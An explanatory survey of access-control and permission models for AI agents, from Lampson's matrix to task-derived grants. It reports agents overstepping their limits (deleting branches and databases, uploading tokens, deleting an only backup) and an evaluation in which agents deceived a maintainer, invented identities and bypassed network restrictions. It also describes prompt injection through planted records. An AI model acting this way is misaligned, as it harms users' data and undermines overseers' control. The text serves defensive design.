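# Permission and authority models for software agents acting on a computer

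## Why an agent on a computer needs permissions of its own

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, through tools, to meet a goal that a user has set. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, change it and email it to somebody. Agents now edit code, tidy folders, fill in web forms and update company records. Limiting what they may do is a problem of access control, the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which file, program or service. The field is decades old and many of its ideas apply to agents, but it developed around programs whose developers had fixed their behaviour in advance, whereas an agent decides what to do as it runs.

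An agent works in a loop. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model drafts a plan and issues a tool call, which is a request for software outside the model to read, change, run or send something. That software carries out the request and returns a result, which the model processes before issuing another tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That one request can lead the agent to search the mail, retrieve several messages and write to the disk. Agents that work through the screen follow the same loop with cruder tools, receiving screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes.

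The model only produces text, so a tool call has no effect on the computer until other software executes it. That software can check permissions first and block the call.

### Whose rights the agent uses

By default, an agent runs with the user's permissions. Operating systems give rights to accounts, and a program can usually do whatever the account of the person who started it can do. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply to whatever a program does because of who runs it, without anyone specifying them for each action. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) points out that on an ordinary desktop these permissions cover the browser cookies that keep the user signed in, the keys to other machines, personal files and the company's internal services.

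They also measured how much of this a task needs. The bare machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system's core) and over 100,000 files. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, agents used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. People doing the same tasks by hand also used only a small part of the machine, so they too had far more authority than the tasks required. These measurements were made after the fact, however, and it is much harder to know beforehand which files a task will need.

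Commercial products mostly soften this default without removing it. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before it edits files, runs commands that could modify the system, or uses its file tools outside the folder where it started. According to Anthropic's documentation, that folder boundary is only a prompt, and a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. To have the operating system enforce a boundary, the user has to turn on a sandbox, an enclosed environment with its own limits on file and network access. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

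Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview, off by default, in which each agent runs under its own account. That account can get access to six common folders in the user's profile, such as Documents and Downloads. The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues for the same idea on the grounds that people rarely share their full privileges even with people they trust.

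### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose rights count in deciding whether to allow an action. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system, which is one reason to make the agent a principal in its own right. If the agent acts under the user's name, nobody can tell from the log which of the two deleted a file.

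A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading supplier records. Authority is everything a principal can access and bring about with its permissions, which can be more than each permission allows on its own. For example, someone who may read the price list and send email has the authority to leak the price list.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines two more terms needed for work delegated to agents. A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user gives an agent for one task, along with the conditions attached to it. An approval is a person's explicit yes to one sensitive action or to a wider grant. An action that the grant does not cover is out of scope, even when the agent has a tool that could perform it.

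Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles recur in nearly everything written on the subject. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Under complete mediation, the system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The two principles depend on each other, because a narrow grant does little to limit a program that can bypass the check, and even a thorough check stops nothing if the grant covers everything.

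Agents strain both least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege assumes a known job, and a phone app more or less has one, because its developer picks the permissions for a fixed purpose and the user sees them at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has only the user's request, and the next request may call for different rights. The agent can also reach one goal by several plans that use different records and services. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, but Zhou and Zhang note that a single action by an agent may have effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, so a check on the first call may miss most of what follows.

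### The supplier report

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant agent to compile a report from approved supplier records, have a second agent review it, and email it to Alice, a contact at a partner firm. This example adapts one from Zhou and Zhang. The task crosses four boundaries, and each needs its own decision.

| Boundary | What the task needs | What the employee's full rights might also allow |
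|---|---|---|
| Reading records | The approved supplier records | Every other file and record the employee can open |
| Using a hosted service | Possibly nothing; otherwise, permission to disclose particular inputs to one service | Uploading any file to any service |
| Sharing the draft with a second agent | Access to the draft, for review | Handing over the source records and the employee's logins as well |
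| Sending the report outside | One email to Alice with the reviewed report | Any message, with any attachment, to anyone |

Permission to cross one boundary does not include permission to cross the next. The employee may be allowed to read a record but not to show it to another firm. The boundary with a hosted service is the easiest to overlook, because the report may look the same whether the assistant processes the records on the employee's own machine or sends them to an outside service. If the assistant uses the hosted service, another organisation receives the data.

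An approval may also no longer hold by the time the email is sent, because Alice may change jobs or the employee may withdraw the approval while the email waits in a queue.

### Harm without a break-in

An agent can do damage with only its user's ordinary rights. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of work on a codebase held on a server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's authentication token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster. In the third, an agent attempted to run migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, against a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model taking initiative in a way the user had not intended. The access the agents already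 had was evidently enough for the deletion and the upload. Anthropic responded by building a classifier that screens such actions in the person's place. The page gives no rates, so it is unclear how often such incidents happen.

Companies outside the AI labs have lost data in the same way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup stored on the same volume.

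They then tested for the behaviour directly, on harmless requests and with the products' permission checks switched off. In one scenario the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder with five files: two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old backup that is the only copy of the live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, which real users' prompts seldom do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage.

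The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, the product that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped least. A follow-up by an overlapping team makes this weaker evidence for permission prompts than it appears. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks, though this doesn't represent everyday use because their method steers towards the scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour. They also attribute more of the variation to the product than to the model, but their highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands paired with a model called GLM-5. The two benchmarks choose and score their runs differently, and it would be rash to rank products on either.

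The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

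AISI had deliberately given the agents in its sandbox internet access so that they could download tools, and had disabled the filters that developers normally put on their models. The task called for some downloads, but the agents could reach the whole open internet. None of them broke out of the sandbox. One used Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some network restrictions, but these were GitHub's, not AISI's. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses capabilities it already has to go far beyond its task. In a containment failure, by contrast, an agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's models did in research evaluations that the company described in August 2026.

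AISI urges caution because its test conditions were unusual. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents were treating the situation as fiction. Still, some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most work resumed around the start of October, after the institute had added live monitoring and tightened internet access, so a good part of the remedy was to narrow the agents' permissions.

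### Four causes, one defence

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and all of them could apply to an assistant working on the supplier report. The assistant may be overeager and, when a record is missing, try a password it found in a settings file to fetch the record from another system. It may make an honest mistake, such as picking the wrong Alice from the address book. It may be affected by prompt injection, where it mistakes text it reads for a legitimate instruction. For example, a supplier's record might contain an instruction to forward every price list to an outside address. Security engineers would recognise this as a case of a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Finally, the model may be misaligned and copy the records somewhere in pursuit of a goal of its own.

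Before the AISI incident, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned goals in practice. The incident does not fit neatly under any of the four headings. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that deception emerged along the way. On that account, the incident would be a case of extreme overeagerness, but AISI is still analyzing it.

Access control can stop an action before anyone knows why the agent attempted it, because a check on a tool call only compares the action with the grant. If the grant covers only the approved records, the reviewing agent and Alice's address at the partner firm, the check can stop the agent from using the borrowed password, contacting the wrong Alice, forwarding the price lists or making the secret copy.

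Even a well-trained model needs permissions, because training makes harmful actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time. An attacker can keep trying until an attempt falls in the remaining 1%. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "alignment is not a substitute for authorization", and allows an agent no effect without a standing grant.

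Permissions limit the damage from all four causes but do not eliminate it, because an agent can still do harm using only the access it was granted. For example, a line planted in an approved supplier record could lead the assistant to put a false price in the report. Every check would pass, because the records, the reviewer and the recipient were all authorized.

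## What the classic access control models say about an agent

Researchers have published access control models since about 1970. A model consists of a scheme for recording who may do what and the rule software uses to grant or deny a request. Each of the main models can express only part of what the supplier report needs, and the missing part differs from model to model.

### The access matrix

The oldest of them is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave each row to a domain, meaning a context with its own set of powers in which a program runs, and each column to an object that needs protecting, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what that domain may do to that object. For the supplier report, a small matrix could look like this:

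| | Approved supplier records | Other company files | The report | Mail to Alice | Mail to anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | read, write | read, write | owner, read, write | send | send |
| Assistant | read | | read (with copy flag), write | send | |
| Reviewing agent | | | read | | |

If the assistant runs under the employee's account, it has ambient authority. It has no row of its own in the table, so the software checks its requests against the employee's row at the top.

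Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so nobody stores it whole. Storing it by column gives each object an access control list of who may do what to it. Storing it by row gives each domain a set of capabilities. A capability is a token that a program cannot forge, which names one object and carries the right to use it. The assistant would hold one for the records, one for the report and one for mail to Alice. Both methods store the same information, but an access list makes it easy to find everyone who can open a given file, while a set of capabilities makes it easy to find everything the assistant can reach, which is what a user wants to know when handing over a task.

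Many systems combine access lists and capabilities. In Lampson's account, opening a file means passing a list check once and receiving a capability that serves for every later access. This saves time, but it reuses an old check, which Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. A later change to the list may not affect a file that is already open.

Lampson's copy flag, which appears once in the table, controls who may pass a permission on. The assistant can enter "read" in the reviewing agent's row because its own "read" carries the flag, and it can leave the flag off the copy so that the reviewing agent cannot pass the permission on. Lampson wanted the flag to stop an undebugged subordinate program from "wantonly giving away access", and a second agent raises the same worry. The flag governs only permissions, so an agent that may read the report can still copy its contents into anything it may write.

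The matrix also does not account for time. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, point out that the decision depends only on whether the subject holds the permission. The software keeps no record of earlier accesses or of how often a permission has been used, and it can revoke a permission but not suspend it. An assistant that may send mail to Alice may therefore do so before or after the review, any number of times.

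### Roles, attributes and relationships

Filling in cells person by person is tedious in a company with thousands of employees, and much of the later work on access control tries to avoid it.

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, which represent job functions, and assigns users to those roles. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn as the original. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) developed the idea into a family of models. A user opens a session and activates some of their roles, and the session has the combined permissions of the active ones. The user can leave a powerful role inactive until a task needs it. A company could create a "supplier reporting" role that covers only the approved records and start the assistant in a session with only that role active.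 It could also declare "report writer" and "report reviewer" mutually exclusive, so that the assistant cannot review its own work.

Roles work well for people because an organisation's functions change slowly. An agent may get a new job every few minutes, and creating a role for each request amounts to filling in the matrix by hand again. Roles also don't control the order in which steps happen. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase requisition, which must pass through several steps before it becomes a purchase order. They place such sequences outside their model, so a company that needs them has to add another mechanism.

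Attribute-based control replaces the fixed assignment with a rule that software evaluates at each request. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, gives the standard definition. The rule can draw on properties of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. Nobody has to list the nurses, and a new one gets access as soon as her employer records her job and department.

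The rule might let an agent read a record if the record's status is "approved" and the agent's current task is "supplier report". If a record loses its approval during the task, the agent's next request for it fails, and no one has to edit the rule. The task condition also makes the purpose of the access an explicit part of the rule.

Hu and colleagues write that only the policy language and the available attributes limit what attribute-based rules can express. The dependence on attributes is a significant limitation because someone has to set their values. If the agent sets the value of "current task", a planted instruction can change it too. Similarly, a rule can enforce the order of steps by requiring that the report's status be "reviewed", but other software has to make sure that status is set only after a review.

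Relationship-based access control grants access according to how the requester is related to the owner of the resource. It came out of social networks, where a user might open a photo album to friends of friends. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, credits the name to Gates and argues that the idea has much wider uses. A role describes one person at a time, so designers of role-based systems had resorted to roles such as "manager of John" to express relationships. In the example, Alice may receive the report because she is a contact of the employee who owns it. If someone deletes that relationship when she changes jobs, she loses access.

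Relationships can also be chained. If a rule allowed contacts of contacts, Alice's own contacts could receive the report, so the employee would in effect be letting Alice choose the recipients. That may be convenient, but it gives away a lot of control through a short phrase in the rule.

Fong's most useful idea for agents is the context. A physician who treats a patient in one case and only consults in another should have different access in each. Contexts form a tree, each inheriting relationships from those above it, and only the outermost can be removed. A company could open a context for the supplier report, record in it that the second agent is the reviewer, and delete it when the task ends. This would end the reviewer's access on time, but it wouldn't ensure that the review happens before the email is sent.

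### The confused deputy

All of these schemes check whether the requester holds a right. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how such a check can succeed and still produce the wrong result. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing information, in (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system opened the file because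 the compiler's license allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but its code was written before the directory got that name, and some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until somebody added the license, and to notice the problem its programmers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the operating system's rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

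Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the license, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them. But some programs soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

Capabilities solve the problem more simply. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it, and so can't give one to the compiler.

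An assistant that obeys an instruction planted in a supplier record is in the same position as the compiler in the original confused deputy example. Whoever wrote the record has no access to the company's mail, but the assistant does, so the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority.

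An agent is worse off than Tymshare's compiler in one respect, because text that it reads can change its goal. Tymshare's user could choose where the output went but could not change what the compiler was trying to do. Developers cannot simply forbid agents to take instructions from what they read because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. They compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs. Zhou and Zhang would let a document influence a decision but not authorise anything. For example, an agent may use the company directory to work out which Alice the employee meant, but a directory entry cannot approve a second recipient.

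Capabilities largely enforce that line. An assistant that holds only its three capabilities can do nothing with a stranger's address in a supplier record, because the address is just text. This protection holds even if the trick fools the model completely, but it does not cover tricks that need only the capabilities the assistant already has, such as a false price planted in an approved record. Hardy's solution relied on a programmer who knew which capability to use for each kind of output. In an agent, the model makes that choice as it runs, based on text that may include the attacker's.

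Capabilities also face a practical obstacle, because most agents run on operating systems that give rights to accounts. Hardy held that a system must be built on capabilities, and that some systems that added them to older mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Giving the assistant a limited set of capabilities achieves little if it also has a command line with all the rights of the employee's account.

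### Rights that run out

Two later models tackle the matrix's lack of a clock. Thomas and Sandhu started from paper forms, where a signature on a sales order permits certain things for a limited time. They called the electronic counterpart of one signature an authorization-step. It records who may sign, who did sign, which permissions the signature switches on and how many times each can be used. In the classic view, a permission combines a subject, an object and an action. They added two more elements:

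P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

Here P is the set of permissions, S the subjects, O the objects, A the actions, U the usage and validity counts, and AS the authorization-steps that the permissions belong to. A step starts as dormant, becomes valid when someone authorized to grant it does so, and becomes invalid when someone revokes it or its last permitted use ends. A valid step can also be put on hold, which suspends its permissions without destroying them.

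In the supplier report, the reviewing agent's sign-off could be one step and releasing the email another, and the permission to send to Alice could have a usage count of one. That permission would be inactive until the release step became valid and would disappear after one message.

The order of the steps has to come from a dependency between them. Thomas and Sandhu's "before" dependency applies only if both steps happen, so an assistant that skipped the review would satisfy it. Their concurrency dependency is safer because here it would require the sign-off to be valid whenever the release is valid. It would also stop a queued email from going out if somebody withdrew the sign-off.

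Of the older models, this one fits the example best. However, someone has to define the workflow first, and Thomas and Sandhu imagined a security officer doing this with user-friendly tools. Their paper describes a design, and a prototype was still being built when they wrote it.

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), have a more basic objection to the matrix. A right in the matrix exists whether or not anyone is using it, and it permits repeated access until somebody revokes it. In usage control, the software determines whether a right exists when the request arrives, and it can keep checking while the use continues. The decision can depend on attributes of the subject and object, on obligations (things somebody must do, such as accepting a licence) and on conditions such as the time of day. The attributes can also change through use. Park and Sandhu illustrate this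 with prepaid credit:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)

preUpdate: credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r)

A subject s may exercise right r on object o only if s has enough credit to pay for it, and the software deducts the price before the use begins. If the assistant starts with a credit of one and a message to Alice costs one, it can write to her once. Enough credit is necessary but need not be sufficient, so the company can add other requirements, such as an obligation that the reviewing agent sign off first. An obligation may fall on someone other than the requester, as in Park and Sandhu's example of a parent who has to agree before a child can join an online community.

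Checks during use suit actions that take a while. If a hosted service is fetching the supplier records one by one, the employee can withdraw permission halfway and stop it from fetching the rest. These checks can't undo the email once it has been sent.

This flexibility requires the company to trust whatever updates the attributes, as well as their source. Park and Sandhu also acknowledge that working out in advance which rights will be available is harder than looking them up in a table. This matters to an employee about to hand over a task, who may have no row to check before the agent starts. Park and Sandhu set delegation aside, so their paper offers no rule for what the assistant may pass to the reviewing agent.

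### Old principles and unplanned steps

Set against the needs of the supplier report, the models compare as follows.

| Model | The right records and recipient | Purpose | Review before sending | One email only | What the email does outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access matrix | Yes, cell by cell | No | No | No | No |
| Role-based | Yes, through a role | Only with a role for each task | No | No | No |
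| Attribute-based | Yes, by rule | If trusted software records the task | If trusted software records the review | If other software keeps the count | Only as a label |
| Relationship-based | Yes, through the owner's relationships | Only through a context for the task | No | No | No |
| Task-based | Yes | Through the task behind each permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usage control | Yes | As an attribute | Yes, as an obligation | Yes | Only as a label |

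The last column has so little in it because these models hardly deal with what an action means. Sandhu and colleagues treat permissions as "uninterpreted symbols" to some extent, and "owner" is the only permission with any significance in Lampson's system. In the matrix, "read" and "send" are two strings, though a mistaken email to a partner firm is usually much harder to put right than a mistaken read.

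Security researchers disagree about how much new theory agents require. Surapani and colleagues write that no individual principle in their review is new. They want the old principles applied at each tool call, with a fresh decision on whose authority the agent is using, for what task and through which chain of delegation, instead of broad trust at the start. This approach has much to recommend it, because a tool call usually has a named tool and definite arguments, so software can apply any of the models in the table before the call runs.

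Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the old policies rely on knowing a program's job, and that this assumption fails for agents. Analysts can examine a conventional program's code to find which permissions it needs, but an agent in effect writes a new program for each request. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write on the page, so the policy should change, but by now the agent's context may contain text that strangers wrote there. Wiping the context and deriving a new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

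The tool call may not always be a good place to check permissions. An agent that works through the screen issues clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point is useless unless the software can tell what the button there does.

The two sides partly agree. Surapani and colleagues accept that existing mechanisms don't fully handle agents, which combine features such as unpredictable planners, tools discovered along the way and decisions influenced by untrusted text. They also say there is still no settled way to limit the combined effect of many calls. They seem right on the narrower point that a lookup in the matrix gives the same answer whether a programmer or a language model chose the request. Christodorescu and colleagues identify a problem that comes earlier, when somebody has to fill in the cells. An administrator could write the entries for the supplier report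 by hand in a few minutes, but the employee's next request may arrive before then and will need different entries.

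## Turning a user's request into a limited grant

The employee who asks for the supplier report states a goal, but software that checks tool calls needs a list of the operations the assistant may perform, the resources it may use and the limits that apply. A person or program has to produce that list between the request and the first tool call.

The permissions that online services offer are usually too coarse. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, each covering a fixed set of operations. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. An OAuth scope can permit transfers in general but cannot be limited to this one, so the bank cannot tell the transfer the user requested from any other that the token allows.

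*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system in which the user's request authorises only the specific operations it implies. The paper reports that the system allowed every harmless task and blocked every adversarial call on its benchmark. Surapani and colleagues are more cautious about the approach, because a request can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

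### The grant for the supplier report

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers a compact way to write permissions for parts of an application. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, and a permission pairs a place in the tree with an action. In a calendar, pairing `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` with "read" lets an agent read the events on October 15, 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January. The same permissions apply when an agent uses the calendar through a web page.

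AC4A checks a request by subtracting the permissions the agent holds from those the request needs, and allows the request only if nothing is left over. It refuses an agent that needs to read 14 and 15 October but has permission only for the 15th. The application supplies the subtraction rule and identifies which resources each call touches, so a mistake there can undermine a correct permission.

With AC4A's notation for the records and the file, the grant for the supplier report could look like this:

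| Operation | Resource | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `Suppliers(approved)::Record(?)` | Until the report is sent |
| Create, write | `Folder(Reports)::File(supplier-report)` | Until the reviewing agent signs off |
| Share | The same file, with the reviewing agent | Read only, no passing on |
| Send | Mail to Alice's address at the partner firm | One message, after the sign-off, with the reviewed version attached |
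| Anything else | | Blocked |

The employee mentions the records, the review and Alice, but not the folder, the expiry times or the limit of one message, so whoever writes the grant has to supply them. The table also leaves out the hosted service, so the assistant has to process the records without it.

AC4A's format covers the first two columns well, but the limits need other mechanisms. For example, a rule based only on a call's arguments can check the recipient, but not whether this is the second message.

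Limits can also disappear after someone has written them correctly. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that records the right recipient and content, then converts the grant into a credential that permits sending mail without those limits. The mail service checks the credential properly but would still deliver the report to anyone. Either the service has to receive the missing limits, or other software has to enforce them before the request arrives.

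### Letting a model write the rules

Few employees would write such a table for every request. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems, 12 of which are designed to reduce the effort of specifying permissions, often by having a language model predict them or translate them from ordinary language. But the model may read a planted instruction and write it into the rules.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, that context includes email addresses and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each action against the finished policy, so a planted instruction that misleads the agent cannot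 change the policy.

In one example, a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting mail and lets the agent send it only from the user's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can audit. The subject-line rule is a guess, though, and could block a reply to an urgent message that doesn't have that word in its subject.

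Researchers tested Conseca on 20 office tasks they had written themselves. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks without any policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12 under Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Conseca blocked a planted request to forward security emails, unless the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and included only one planted message.

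*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same precaution to coding agents. The software uses a predicted grant to set an upper limit on the agent's authority for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available.

Fixing the rules early causes problems when a task's steps become clear only along the way. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca has trouble with a request such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email, because the policy model can't read the email.

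Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change during the task. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing `send_email` only when the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes updates as the agent learns more.

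Before an update takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the old and new policies:

Allowed(new) ⊆ Allowed(old)

If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the agent's permissions can shrink but not grow.

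Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on office, banking and travel tasks. The first policy, without updates, reduced the share to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates expanded the policy, so a person would seldom have needed to make a decision.

The 1.0% figure comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore could not stop anything, and the protection depended on how well the model wrote the rules. It probably helped that the model decides whether the policy may need an update before seeing the tool's output, and reads the output only if so. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout the AgentDojo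 test, so it shows more about stopping harmful actions than about limiting what an agent reads.

### The smallest set that covers a plan

Conseca and Progent rely on a model to judge which permissions a task needs, whereas *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them. The agent submits a plan listing its intended calls, and MiniScope finds the least-privileged set of OAuth scopes that permits all of them. The user approves any new scopes.

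The calculation is hard because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Suppose a plan has to look up a contact and send a message. A "contacts" scope permits three operations, including the lookup, and a "mail" scope permits five, including the lookup and the sending. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives the agent both scopes, though "mail" alone would be enough.

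MiniScope solves this by integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Let x(v) be 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it does not:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for every call in the plan, summing over the scopes that permit that call.

The penalty for a scope is the number of operations it permits. This is easy to compute, but it treats reading a calendar and deleting it as equally serious. It also counts an operation twice when two chosen scopes both permit it, so the solver may select one broad scope over two overlapping ones that together permit fewer operations.

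Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same plans and a list of which scopes permit which calls, then asked for the least privilege needed. The proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and the open models in 20–34%. Most of the proprietary models' mistakes granted too much, and mistakes were much more common on tasks involving several applications. GPT-5's answers allowed 3–12% more operations than the solver's on average, while Qwen 3's allowed more than twice as many as the solver's on tasks across several applications.

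Human developers also grant too much access. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could modify and delete mail although its interface offered only read functions.

Even a perfect solver may not find a single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8–33.3% of the tasks had at least two sufficient minimal grants, each allowing something the other did not. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Real users may ask for a different mix of tasks, so these rates describe the permission tables better than everyday work.

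One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A BigQuery scope permits 286 operations, some of which change data. A read-only scope for Google's cloud permits 565 operations across many more services. MiniScope's cost formula would favour the BigQuery scope, but a company worried mainly about damage to its data might reasonably choose the read-only scope.

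Xu then asked six frontier models to choose from lists of sufficient grants. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which include the number of operations and services within reach. Recent models seem good at rejecting a grant that plainly contains a smaller one, but worse at comparing two that differ in kind. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems sensible if there are only two or three.

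### Choosing a plan that fits

MiniScope finds the least authority needed for the plan it receives, but that plan may be needlessly intrusive. In the supplier report, one plan processes the approved records on the employee's machine, while another downloads a broader set of records and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Even if a solver showed that the second plan needs all its permissions, the employee would still be granting more than the task requires.

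Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Let G be the permissions in the current grant and A(p) the permissions that plan p requires. Among the plans that would produce a good enough report, the agent should look for one where

A(p) ⊆ G

If several plans fit the grant, the agent can compare how much data each exposes, what it costs and how much effort it requires from the user. The agent should ask for more access only if no plan fits, and it could also offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the request. Some planners also use labels on the data.

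An agent may have to explore before it knows which plans are available. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first, since choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. For example, the assistant could list the names of the approved records before it gets permission to read them.

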